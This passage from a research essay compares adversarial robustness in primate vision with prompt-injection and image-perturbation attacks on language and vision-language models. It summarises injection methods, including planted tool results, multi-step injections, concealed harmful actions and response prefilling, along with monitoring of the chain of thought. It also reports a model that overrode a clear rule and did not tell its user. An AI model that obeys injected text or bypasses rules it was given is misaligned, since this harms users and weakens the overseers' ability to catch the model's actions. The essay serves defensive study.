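The two systems differ more sharply in how they combine the attacker's material with their own intermediate results. In a language model, both are tokens in one sequence. A web page, the user's question and the model's own reasoning all enter at the same point and pass through the same layers, and the model can draw on any of them in the same way when it computes its next token.

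An image has no such access to the later visual areas. It can change activity in IT cortex only through the earlier areas, each of which transforms the signal. An attacker can look for a perturbation that eventually has a large effect on IT, but cannot simply place a pattern there. Within each area, feedback carrying the cortex's own intermediate results arrives in different layers than new input from the eye, so a neuron's inputs are at least partly sorted by source. A later area can still feed back a mistake, but the mistake has to arise inside the system.

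Developers of language models try to provide a similar separation with labels, which mark whether text comes from the system's operator, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. They train the model to give each source a different level of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels make a difference inside the model. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a text's label from the model's internal activations. The training texts were identical apart from their labels, so the probe could not learn to rely on style.

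The experimenters then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's text. Text that sounded like reasoning produced the same internal pattern whatever its label. In a test on four models and 200 real conversations, text written in the style of a user still scored between 76% and 88% as user text after they labelled it as tool output.

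Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like a user's text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like one. They conclude that a model identifies the source of a text mainly by cues that an attacker controls. They probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish the sources better. But if the result holds generally, an attacker can give planted text the authority of the model's own reasoning without access to the chain of thought.

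Some attackers have had that access, because several services used to let software developers supply the beginning of a response for the model to continue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew this option with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and described it as a significant avenue for misuse in earlier models. Budget forcing uses the same kind of access for a harmless purpose, inserting "Wait," into what the model treats as its reasoning. Whoever runs the software can add to the chain far more precisely than any experimenter can insert a thought into a viewer's visual cortex.

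### Untrusted text that arrives through tools

In the attacks discussed so far, the attacker's text is in the prompt from the start. Many language models now work as agents, which use tools such as web search, email and a command line. The model writes a request to a tool, and software runs the request and adds the result to the sequence before the model continues. An agent that works longer therefore often reads more outside text as well as producing more reasoning.

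The model cannot protect itself by ignoring every instruction in a tool's output. *RAISED* (2026), a proposal for training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a page that tells the reader to enter a code sent to their inbox. An agent has to follow this instruction to finish the job. It needs to work out which instructions serve the user's request, and it cannot do this just by checking whether they came from a tool.

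Eye movements also bring in new input partway through, and what a viewer has already seen can influence where they look next, much as an agent uses earlier results to choose its next search. But each new fixation on a perturbed photograph lands on another part of the same picture, and the attacker fixed the whole perturbation in advance. A web search can bring in text from someone who had no influence on the task until then. That text also stays in the sequence in full, whereas an earlier fixation leaves only a trace in the viewer's memory. An agent is more like a person following a series of signs, some of which an attacker has put up.

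Attackers can spread a malicious goal over a sequence of tool results so that no single one looks suspicious. *ROPE* (2026) describes attacks that do this through an agent's inbox, calendar and files. Without a defence, they succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and 29% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tests that plant only one instruction at the start would miss these attacks. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism of InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that always plants its instruction in the first tool result.

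An agent can also follow an injected instruction and still complete the user's task, whereas a viewer who mistakes a spider for a snake has lost the correct answer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection in agents, a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a normal part of the job and completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

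*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest that required this concealment in most scenarios. In those, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final response. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers switched reasoning off in ten of the 13 models, so the results show how common the weakness is but provide little evidence about whether longer reasoning helps.

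Newer models do better against attacks from this series of contests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against that model. The chance was 9.2% against the most robust model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

### Does longer reasoning help an agent?

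Wu and colleagues argue that tools make long reasoning risky even when the chain is hidden. If a model can call a tool while reasoning, an unsafe call takes effect at once, and the model cannot undo it later. In that case, the one-way measure describes a real harm. They tested this with 750 prompts containing planted text meant to trigger a particular call. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. But the test only simulated tool use. The models could not natively call tools while reasoning, so the prompt explained how to write a call, but no software would carry it out.

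Anthropic's tests used agents that could take actions, and compared the same model with and without "thinking", the company's name for a chain of thought. The attacker was an automated system that Gray Swan, a security company, trained on the test scenarios. The September results replace earlier ones in which some runs labelled "without thinking" had used it.

| Share of attempts that succeeded, without extra safeguards | With thinking | Without thinking |
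|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding, earlier attacker | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Thinking reduced the attacker's success in four of the six comparisons and increased it in two. The Opus 5 figures are harder to interpret because a safety filter sent many of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, including 57% of those in the first coding test. Thinking also had mixed effects on Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests from July, it cut the success rate of attacks from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing.

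Anthropic had found a similar reversal in February. On one benchmark of tool use, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 21.7% of the time with thinking and 14.8% without. The company called this a departure from previous Claude models, which thinking had made more robust, and said its other tests of Opus 4.6 did not show the reversal. Yet Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, show a larger reversal in computer use, where a single attempt succeeded 41.8% of the time with thinking and 19.0% without.

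These tests switch reasoning on or off rather than varying its length, so they cannot confirm or refute a scaling law. They are evidence against any general rule that reasoning protects or endangers agents, because the same model can gain robustness in one setting and lose it in another. Nobody has yet explained why, and Anthropic could not examine the scenarios behind the February result because the benchmark's owners keep them private.

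### What a readable chain offers defenders

The main counterargument is that a chain of thought is exposed to defenders as well as attackers. A developer can read the steps, see where a model went wrong, and train it on chains that apply a rule correctly. With visual recurrence, by contrast, researchers can record activity from the cortex, but the recordings do not contain sentences that anyone can check against a rule, and no trainer can correct a particular cycle of a viewer's neural activity.

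One incident from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude shows the benefit of readable reasoning. A near-final version of Claude Opus 5 used a command-line tool to open a web page, although its instructions prohibited this. In its chain of thought, the model acknowledged that the rule was clear, then argued that such a reading would be absurd and concluded that the rule did not apply. It did not tell the user. No attacker was involved, but the case resembles a successful injection because the problem was visible in the chain of thought and not in the final response.

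Reading chains at scale is harder. Dziemian and colleagues note that long and complicated reasoning is hard to inspect, and that the leading companies rarely show users the raw text. Hiding the text keeps it from attackers, but also from users and outside researchers, so the company has to do most of the inspection. A chain is also useful only to the extent that it reflects the computation behind the answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, could control the content of its reasoning more reliably than most earlier models. The company takes this as weak evidence that the chain may become harder to monitor.

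Even an accurate record may not show what caused an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' decisions, describes a log in which an agent opens a web page and later sends an email. The log does not show whether the recipient's address came from the user, the page or the model's own reasoning. To trace the address, a defender has to record the origin of each piece of information as it moves through the system. *ROPE* uses such records to block harmful tool calls that depend on values from text an attacker could have written. With ROPE in place, none of the attacks spread over several tool results succeeded. In effect, ROPE adds from outside the model some of the separation by source that is built into the cortex's wiring.

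Other defences check text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's products scan tool results for planted instructions, which reduced the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%. The scan is possible because the outside text arrives in separate, readable pieces, whereas a defender has no similar chance to check visual input between eye fixations.

However, training a model to be suspicious has a drawback. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that cannot tell its own reasoning from an imitation can resist the imitation only by distrusting everything that sounds like reasoning, including its real chain of thought. It would then act less consistently on its own conclusions, so its chain would be a poorer guide to what it was going to do, and reading it would help defenders less.

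## The view that robustness lies in the underlying representation

According to the representation view, most differences in robustness arise when a picture is encoded, and extra processing time mainly benefits systems that are already fairly robust. A longer look or a longer chain of thought can correct a mistake only by using evidence that is still present in the system. If a perturbed picture of a spider leaves usable evidence of a spider in IT cortex, or in the part of a model that encodes pictures, extra time can bring it out. Otherwise, further processing has little to work with except what the attacker added.

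### Attacking neurons in IT cortex

If the view is right about vision, a small perturbation should change activity in IT cortex much less than it changes activity in the corresponding layer of an ordinary image classifier. Guo, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), using 21 recording sites in a monkey's IT cortex. Each site picks up spikes from several neighbouring neurons.

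Let rᵢ(x) be the response of site i to a picture x. The normalised sensitivity of the site at perturbation size ε is

s̃ᵢ(ε) = (1/σᵢ) · E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ],

where the average E runs over pictures and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many clean pictures. A value of 1 means that the worst perturbation shifts the site by one standard deviation of its normal variation from picture to picture. Dividing by σᵢ makes it possible to compare a neuron, measured in spikes per second, with an artificial unit whose output has no natural scale.

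The perturbation limits (ε) here range from 1 to 10, measured in the ℓ2 norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 size of 1.73. A perturbation of ε = 1 spread evenly over a whole picture changes each value by less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and one of ε = 10 changes each value by about seven steps. Elsayed and colleagues' limit of 32 steps per value corresponds to an ℓ2 size of 48.7. When people had to judge whether two briefly shown pictures were identical, they detected the ε = 1 perturbations 51% of the time, which is close to guessing.

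To find effective perturbations, Guo and colleagues fitted an artificial network to predict responses at the 21 sites and optimised their attacks against that network. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated the process for six days. At ε = 1, the change in firing the attacks produced grew 2.7-fold from the second day to the sixth. Random noise had a much smaller effect.

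By the end, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks.

The figure for IT cortex is a lower bound. The definition requires the worst perturbation, but the experimenters could only find the worst one for their imperfect copy of each site. A better copy could reveal perturbations that change the site's firing more. They also subtracted any change in firing opposite to the copy's prediction, which prevents random variation from inflating the estimate but can make it too low. They had full access to the artificial networks and kept the best of 100 searches, so those figures should be close to the true maximum. Better attacks would therefore widen the gap between IT cortex and the adversarially trained networks, and shrink IT cortex's tenfold advantage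 over the standard network.

The result for adversarially trained networks is good evidence for the representation view because those networks are feedforward. Training alone made their units at least as stable as IT sites, without recurrence or extra time. The monkey evidence is less clear. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for another 100, and the experimenters counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. This window includes the feedforward sweep and some early recurrent activity, so either could explain the measured stability. The study also cannot show whether a perturbation's effect fades later, which matters because IT cortex takes longer to resolve harder pictures.

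### From single sites to what an animal sees

Small perturbations, averaging about 4 in size, made sites respond to pictures from their least preferred category as strongly as to pictures from their most preferred one. At ε = 10, the perturbed pictures drove the sites to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, although the pictures usually did not look like that category.

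Guo and colleagues ask how perception can seem so robust when its components are so sensitive. They suggest that perception may be less robust than it seems. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) supports this by reporting small perturbations that strongly disrupt people's judgements. Alternatively, an unknown mechanism may correct errors across the population of IT neurons or in an area that reads from it.

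Measuring the sensitivity of single sites cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose a later area identifies the object from the average response of N sites. A perturbation that moves one site by s changes the average by only s/N, while one that moves every site by s in the same direction changes it by s. An attacker therefore has to move many sites in a coordinated way to cause a mistake, and the experiment did not test whether this is possible.

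Later work from the same laboratory shows that targeted control of IT activity is possible on a small scale. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues chose target patterns of activity across groups of about ten IT sites and designed perturbations to produce them in three monkeys. On average, the activity moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about 2.6 times as far as in unintended directions. IT cortex contains roughly 10 million neurons, so control over ten sites may not extend to the whole population.

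Because the perturbed pictures looked almost unchanged, Gaziv and colleagues suggested that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same percept, though they did not test what the monkeys perceived. If they are right, vision may be robust because later areas use particular combinations of activity that can stay the same even when individual neurons vary a great deal.

The experimenters also imitated natural viewing by showing eight parts of a scene in sequence, each for about 180 milliseconds. The perturbations still worked about as well, and averaging the activity over several pictures nearly doubled their precision because the unintended effects partly cancelled out. A brain area that combined information over a second or two would therefore receive a cleaner version of the attacker's pattern. This attack is harder than altering one photograph, because each part of the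 scene needs its own perturbation, but it shows that longer viewing does not necessarily help the viewer resist an attack.

### Adversarial training as a source of base robustness

Developers can give an artificial system base robustness through adversarial training. This is easiest to see in vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and the language model reads these along with the text. A method called FARE hardens only the encoder. It starts with the original encoder φ₀ and trains a copy φ to minimise

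E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ].

The hardened encoder learns to give a perturbed image nearly the same representation that the original encoder gave the clean image. Training it requires no labels or changes to the language model.

Hardening usually reduces performance on clean pictures. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard model scored 121 for captioning clean photographs, while a model with the hardened FARE encoder scored 109. An attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 cut those scores to 13 and 67, respectively. More extensive training improves robustness but has not solved the problem. Zaremba and colleagues cite a classifier with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on about five billion examples, that still misclassified 29% of pictures under attack at the same limit.

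A hardened network may not represent pictures as a brain does, even if it is equally stable. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted networks to human brain scans. Standard and adversarially trained networks predicted the scans about equally well, but imperceptible perturbations changed the standard networks' predictions far more. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares networks with areas V4 and IT in two macaques, picture by picture, and finds that adversarial training brings the networks no closer to the monkeys. But it also cites earlier work in which training networks to match monkey IT cortex made them more robust. Evidently, different representations can be similarly robust, so Guo and colleagues' comparison shows that a feedforward network can be as stable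 as IT cortex, but not that the two are stable for the same reason.

### When more computation pays

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, Tavish McDonald, Bo Lei and colleagues apply the representation view to inference-time compute. Under their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), extra computation adds more robustness when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model that has learned to follow instructions and has separately seen perturbed pictures may be able to combine the two to follow an instruction about a perturbed picture. A model that has never seen such perturbations may misread the picture so badly that the instruction is useless.

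The comparison covered three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model. The first had no adversarial training, the second had a FARE encoder, and the third, Delta2, was adversarially trained during both the encoder's pretraining and the full model's instruction tuning.

One experiment tested the effect of a security specification. The picture showed baseball players and a line of insulting text, and the model was prompted to describe only the parts that were not text. The attacker had full access to the model and perturbed the picture, within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, to make the model repeat the insult. The experiment measured robustness by the attacker's loss, −log P(insult), where a higher loss means a more robust model.

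Another experiment varied the amount of computation without using a reasoning model. The attacker tried to make a model call a football a cube, with a much larger limit of 64/255. The prompt told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture, and the experimenters repeated a sentence describing a round ball up to five times. They counted the optimisation steps the attacker needed and averaged the results over similar attacks on the shape, colour and texture of four objects.

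| Model | Adversarial training (ℓ∞ limit) | Average benchmark score under attack (4/255) | Attacker's loss after 300 steps, without and with the specification | Steps to succeed, with 0 and 5 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 1.0 | 2.0; attack succeeded | 6.2; 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Encoder only (2/255) | 20.1 | 7.0; 7.2 | 6.7; 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Encoder and full model (8/255) | 61.5 | 12.4; 21.1 | 25.4; 63.2 |

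The specification helped only Delta2, the most robust model, but it raised the loss there from 12.4 to 21.1, which makes the insult at least 6,000 times less likely. Repetition also helped Delta2 most, both in the number of steps and in proportion. When the experimenters reduced the perturbation limit to 16/255, the model with the FARE encoder gained more from repetition too, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2, though with wide margins of error. This fits the hypothesis, because a smaller perturbation keeps the picture closer to what the model saw in training.

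However, neither experiment gave the model more time to work out an answer. In the first, the experimenters began the model's response with a correct description of the picture. Without that description, the specification had little effect on any of the models, and with random words in its place, Delta2's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. In the second, the repeated sentence contained the correct answer. Random text of the same kind helped much less, so the benefit did not come from length alone. The results show that a robust model makes better use of correct text when its picture is under attack, but a reasoning model would have to produce that text itself from the attacked picture.

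The football attack also makes it less clear what counts as a mistake. The perturbations that fooled the unhardened model looked like noise, but those that fooled Delta2 made the ball's sides visibly straighter. The perturbation limit was twice that of the spider experiment, so the attacker could partly change what the picture showed, making "cube" a less unreasonable answer.

### Reasoning about attacked photographs

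McDonald and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of reasoning time with Attack-Bard, a set of perturbed photographs. Longer reasoning had improved o1's accuracy on these photographs, but the improvement levelled off with 39% of attacks still succeeding. The three LLaVA models had to choose from 30 labels, either directly or after a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens.

| Accuracy without and with a chain of thought | Clean photographs | Attacked photographs | Gap between clean and attacked |
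|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5%; 82.0% | 38.0%; 44.5% | 31.5 points; 37.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5%; 71.0% | 56.0%; 65.5% | 5.5 points; 5.5 points |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0%; 72.5% | 62.0%; 73.0% | none; −0.5 points |

They conclude that only the hardened models gained significantly on attacked photographs. This conclusion depends on their strict threshold of p < 0.01, since the unhardened model's 6.5-point gain had a p-value of 0.042. With 200 photographs, the difference between the unhardened model's gain and the FARE model's is six photographs.

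The last column is more informative because reasoning would narrow the gap if it protected against the attack specifically. The gap did not narrow noticeably in any of the models, and it grew in the unhardened one. The hardened encoders had already removed most or all of the gap before reasoning began, and the chain of thought then helped about equally with both sets of photographs. In this experiment, the representation accounts for nearly all of the protection, and reasoning adds a general improvement that an attack can partly cancel if the representation is weak.

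In another test, each LLaVA model described an attacked photograph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from the description alone. One photograph showed an American coot, a black waterbird. The unhardened model described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. Delta2 described it as a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird after brief reasoning and the right one after longer reasoning. Across the dataset, longer reasoning did not improve Claude's answers when the descriptions came from the unhardened model.

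A vision-language model that does its own reasoning is less restricted, because it can refer back to the encoder's output and not just to a sentence. But the encoder typically processes the picture only once, before the model writes its first token, so a longer chain of thought cannot repair the encoding. Feedback in the visual cortex can reach the areas that form the representation, so it may change the representation while the person is still looking. Base robustness is therefore much harder to separate from the effect of extra time in the brain than in the model, where the separation is easy.

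The most direct test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that accepts images. With its original encoder, thousands of tokens of reasoning improved its results on Attack-Bard only a little. After McDonald and colleagues hardened the encoder with FARE, longer reasoning improved them significantly. For a photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times and reached the correct answer. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent, and reached the wrong answer.

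In McDonald and colleagues' supplementary results, some hardening of the encoder made reasoning useful, but the benefit did not keep rising with base robustness. They hardened the encoder with several perturbation limits. A limit of 4/255 gave higher accuracy on attacked photographs before any real reasoning than the larger limits did, but this version improved less with longer reasoning. They suggest that training had already achieved most of the available gain. This training also reduced accuracy on clean photographs, while the versions that kept their clean accuracy all benefited from reasoning.

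### Reasoning steps that include pictures

If extra steps inherit the weaknesses of the representation they work from, they can also make those weaknesses worse. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a form of reasoning in which a model selects the part of a picture most relevant to a question, crops it, and answers using both the crop and the original. They tested two models with and without this visual chain of thought on four sets of questions. They altered the pictures with eight ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, and four attacks on the image encoder.

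They measured fragility by the relative drop in accuracy,

(accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy on altered pictures) / accuracy on clean pictures.

When the pictures were altered, accuracy fell by an average of 26.3% with visual chain of thought and 18.6% without it. The drop was larger with visual chain of thought in 70 of 96 comparisons, but accuracy on the altered pictures was still higher with it in 79 of the 96.

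The average mixes attacks with ordinary corruptions, and some of its components are statistically noisy. On photographs of birds, for example, one model without visual chain of thought scored higher on pictures with added noise (64%) than on clean ones (58%). If we average Xu and colleagues' accuracy figures over the four attacks alone, the advantage of visual chain of thought falls from about 16 percentage points on clean pictures to about 5 under attack.

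They trace the fragility mainly to the crop. When an altered picture made the model select the wrong region, its final accuracy fell further, and supplying extra regions from a separate object detector raised accuracy by about 6% on average. This supports the representation view, because a reasoning step was only as reliable as the visual evidence behind it. It also fits the view that explicit steps expose a model to new errors, because the alteration affected both the choice of region and the answer. But if a strict version of the representation view were right, reasoning should give almost no benefit without hardening, and these unhardened models kept a small advantage even under attack.

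### The reply from attacks on text

Those who think more computing time itself makes models robust can answer that most of this evidence concerns images. Longer reasoning made text attacks on the o1 models less successful, although the models had no adversarial training against those attacks. Wu and colleagues found that it also made the final answers of several smaller open models more robust. If reasoning could only use robustness that a developer had built in against a particular attack, these models should have gained little.

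RICH can explain most of these results. Planted instructions are written in ordinary sentences, so a language model represents them well without any hardening. It still has to apply the rule about ignoring them, and reasoning helps with that. Ordinary training therefore provides the base robustness for text, while images require adversarial training. A larger model size does not make up for the lack of that training. With a chain of thought, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B went from 27.0% to 27.5% on Attack-Bard and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 13.0% to 18.0%, although both are far larger than the LLaVA models.

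The soft-token attacks are harder to explain this way. RICH fits the success of the unrestricted vectors, which lie far from the training data. But longer reasoning also helped against capped vectors, and the one that Zaremba and colleagues examined was still relatively far from every real token. Either reasoning can help with inputs quite unlike the training data, or capped vectors are close to that data in some other sense.

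The hypothesis does not yet settle which, because it includes no independent measure of how close an attacked input's components are to the training data. As substitutes for that measure, McDonald and colleagues vary the amount of adversarial training and the perturbation size, which works well for comparing versions of the same model on the same pictures. But in comparisons across text, soft tokens and images, it is too easy to decide after the fact that an input was close enough to the training data whenever reasoning helped.

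### An experiment that could separate the views

A fair test would vary base robustness and reasoning time separately, and measure base robustness before any reasoning. Experimenters could harden one model's image encoder to several degrees while keeping its accuracy on clean pictures the same. They could then train a simple classifier on each encoder's output to measure how often the correct object can still be recovered from an attacked picture. They could then increase each version's reasoning time until its accuracy stopped improving, optimising a new attack for each reasoning time.

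The two views differ on where improvement ends for weakly hardened versions. If reasoning time itself protects, the gap between their accuracy on clean and attacked pictures should eventually close. If the representation sets the limit, their accuracy on attacked pictures should level off early, close to what the simple classifier could recover, and further reasoning should not raise it. Finding that hardened versions improve faster would not be enough to distinguish the views, because a weak starting point could slow progress even if time protects, much as a majority vote needs more readings when each one is barely better than chance.

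A similar experiment on vision could extend Guo and colleagues' method. A monkey would report what it saw while a perturbed picture stayed in view for half a second, and a mask would interrupt processing on some trials. The experimenters would track how far the perturbation shifted the combination of IT activity that distinguishes the object's category. A small shift from the start would support the representation view, whereas a large initial shift that faded only without a mask would support recurrence. If the shift stayed large and the monkey still answered correctly, the correction would have to occur beyond IT cortex.

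## What an additional step computes

Extra time can correct a mistake only if the system moves from a state the attack has distorted to a less distorted one. The visual cortex and a reasoning model change state by different rules, and those rules affect which mistakes each can undo.

### Overwriting a state and extending a record

A recurrent visual network replaces its activity at every moment. If h(t) is the activity of all its neurons at time t and x is the picture, then

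h(t+1) = f(h(t), x).

Every step applies the same function f, and h always has the same size, with one number for each neuron. Each update overwrites the previous values of h, so h(t) must contain anything the network retains from its initial response.

A reasoning model adds to a record and erases nothing. If r(t) is the prompt followed by t tokens of reasoning, and c(t+1) is the next token, then

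r(t+1) = r(t) followed by c(t+1).

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) contrast recurrent networks, which filter information as it arrives, with transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps everything and often puts off selecting what matters until it needs it. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes both with one formula, in which the state is a table with g(t) rows. An ordinary recurrent network always has one row, and a transformer gains a row with each token. But *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) points out that a transformer has only a fixed number of sequential operations in which to read the whole table before it writes the next token.

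Writing down a reasoning step does part of what feedback does in the cortex. Within a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers, so the lower layers cannot use a conclusion that a higher layer reached on an earlier word. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, a man takes a day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, but then answered that the bank very likely had a cash machine. Their explanation, based on measurements of a smaller model, is that the meaning "river bank" emerges only in the deeper layers, while the lower layers start again from the ambiguous word. If the model writes out its conclusion, that text enters at the lowest layer and every layer can use it. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) concludes that a chain of thought approximates recurrence in this computational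 sense.

The approximation is narrow. Cortical feedback can carry a graded pattern across many neurons, but only the token just written returns from the top of a language model to the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits. Choosing a token is a little like rounding. A slight disturbance inside the model usually leaves the next token unchanged, and then the text contains no trace of it. Occasionally the disturbance changes the token, and all the text after it can be different.

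### Why settling does not remove an attack

A recurrent network that has settled into a steady state has not necessarily escaped the attack. Suppose that, for any one picture, f brings two different states closer together by at least a factor λ, which is less than 1:

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖.

Suppose also that a change in the picture alters the next state by at most K times the size of the change:

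‖f(h, x) − f(h, x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

The first property makes f a contraction, which guarantees that the network settles into the same steady state for a given picture wherever it starts. Now run the network twice from the same start, once on a clean picture and once on a version with a perturbation of size d. If D(t) is the distance between the two runs after t steps, then D(0) = 0 and

D(t+1) ≤ λD(t) + Kd.

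The shift is therefore at most Kd after one step and Kd(1 + λ) after two. With more steps, this bound grows towards Kd/(1 − λ), its value at the fixed point, where further steps no longer change the network's state.

With λ = 0.5, K = 2 and d = 0.1, the shift is at most 0.2 after one step, 0.3 after two, 0.35 after three and 0.4 at the fixed point. A particular network may shift less, but f(h, x) = 0.5h + 2x reaches these limits exactly, so its shift at the fixed point is twice its shift after one step.

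Running the recurrence to its fixed point also doubles the effect of everything else in the picture. If a spider and a snake differ by 1 in x, their states differ by 2 after one step and by 4 at the fixed point. The perturbation's effect is a tenth of that difference both times, so the extra steps neither help nor harm.

A contraction removes the influence of the starting state. With λ = 0.5, a difference between two starting states shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size in ten steps. If a clean picture replaces a perturbed one, the perturbation's effect on the state therefore soon fades. But a perturbation that stays in view enters the state again at every step. If the picture disappears after a glimpse, the perturbation and the spider fade from the state at the same rate under this rule.

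### Expectations that pull towards plausible objects

To correct a mistake, the network has to treat the perturbation differently from the object, and learned expectations are one way to do that. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's review of recurrence describes how this could work on a single still image. The first sweep activates several hypotheses at once. Incompatible hypotheses then suppress each other, compatible ones strengthen each other, and a hypothesis in a higher area feeds back to sharpen the features below it. For example, edges that join up smoothly can reinforce each other where the line between them is faint. Some expectations come from outside vision. In the review's example, someone who rings the doorbell at their mother's house expects to see her open the door, and that expectation can reach the visual cortex only through feedback.

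A network with a single number for its state shows both the benefit and the danger. Let h run from −1 for "snake" to +1 for "spider", and let

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + b),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and b is the evidence that the picture continues to supply. With b = 0, the network has two stable resting states, at about 0.96 and −0.96. Suppose the first sweep gives 0.8 for the clean spider and 0.4 for the perturbed one. The perturbed run then goes through 0.66, 0.87 and 0.94 and comes to rest at 0.96, exactly where the clean run ends. If the attacker keeps pushing towards "snake" with b = −0.1, the resting state moves by only about 0.01.

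A stronger attack that starts the network at −0.1 has the opposite result. The state goes through −0.20, −0.38, −0.64 and −0.85 to −0.96, so a marginal mistake becomes a confident one. This network is not a contraction, because it roughly doubles small differences near the middle of the range. The doubling lets it reach a decision but can also amplify an early error. Near a resting state, the network is insensitive to genuine evidence as well as to attacks, so it could keep answering "spider" when the picture shows a snake.

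Small artificial networks show a similar effect. Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, trained two-layer recurrent networks to name objects, such as handwritten digits, partly hidden behind other objects. The networks received the same picture for four time steps. At first, their internal patterns for the covered digits overlapped, but over the four steps each pattern moved towards that of an uncovered digit of the same class. The later steps reinforced a correct first guess on about 80% of the test pictures and revised the first guess on about 20%, as when the network initially classified a "2" as a "5".

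This supports the idea that feedback can move a network's state towards one that represents a plausible object. But the networks had trained on covered digits, so what they had learned suited the problem. A covering object also removes evidence regardless of the answer, whereas an attacker chooses a perturbation that adds evidence for a particular wrong object. A network that fills gaps with the most plausible interpretation could therefore complete the attacker's object instead of the real one.

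### Late answers in IT cortex

In 2019, neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported some of the best evidence that later activity in the visual cortex improves on earlier activity. They began with 1,320 pictures of objects from ten categories. Some objects were on cluttered backgrounds, and others were partly hidden, deformed or missing parts. People, monkeys and AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network, chose which of two objects each picture showed. The neuroscientists labelled 266 pictures as challenge images because people and monkeys did much better on them than AlexNet, and 149 as control images because the primates and AlexNet did about equally well on them.

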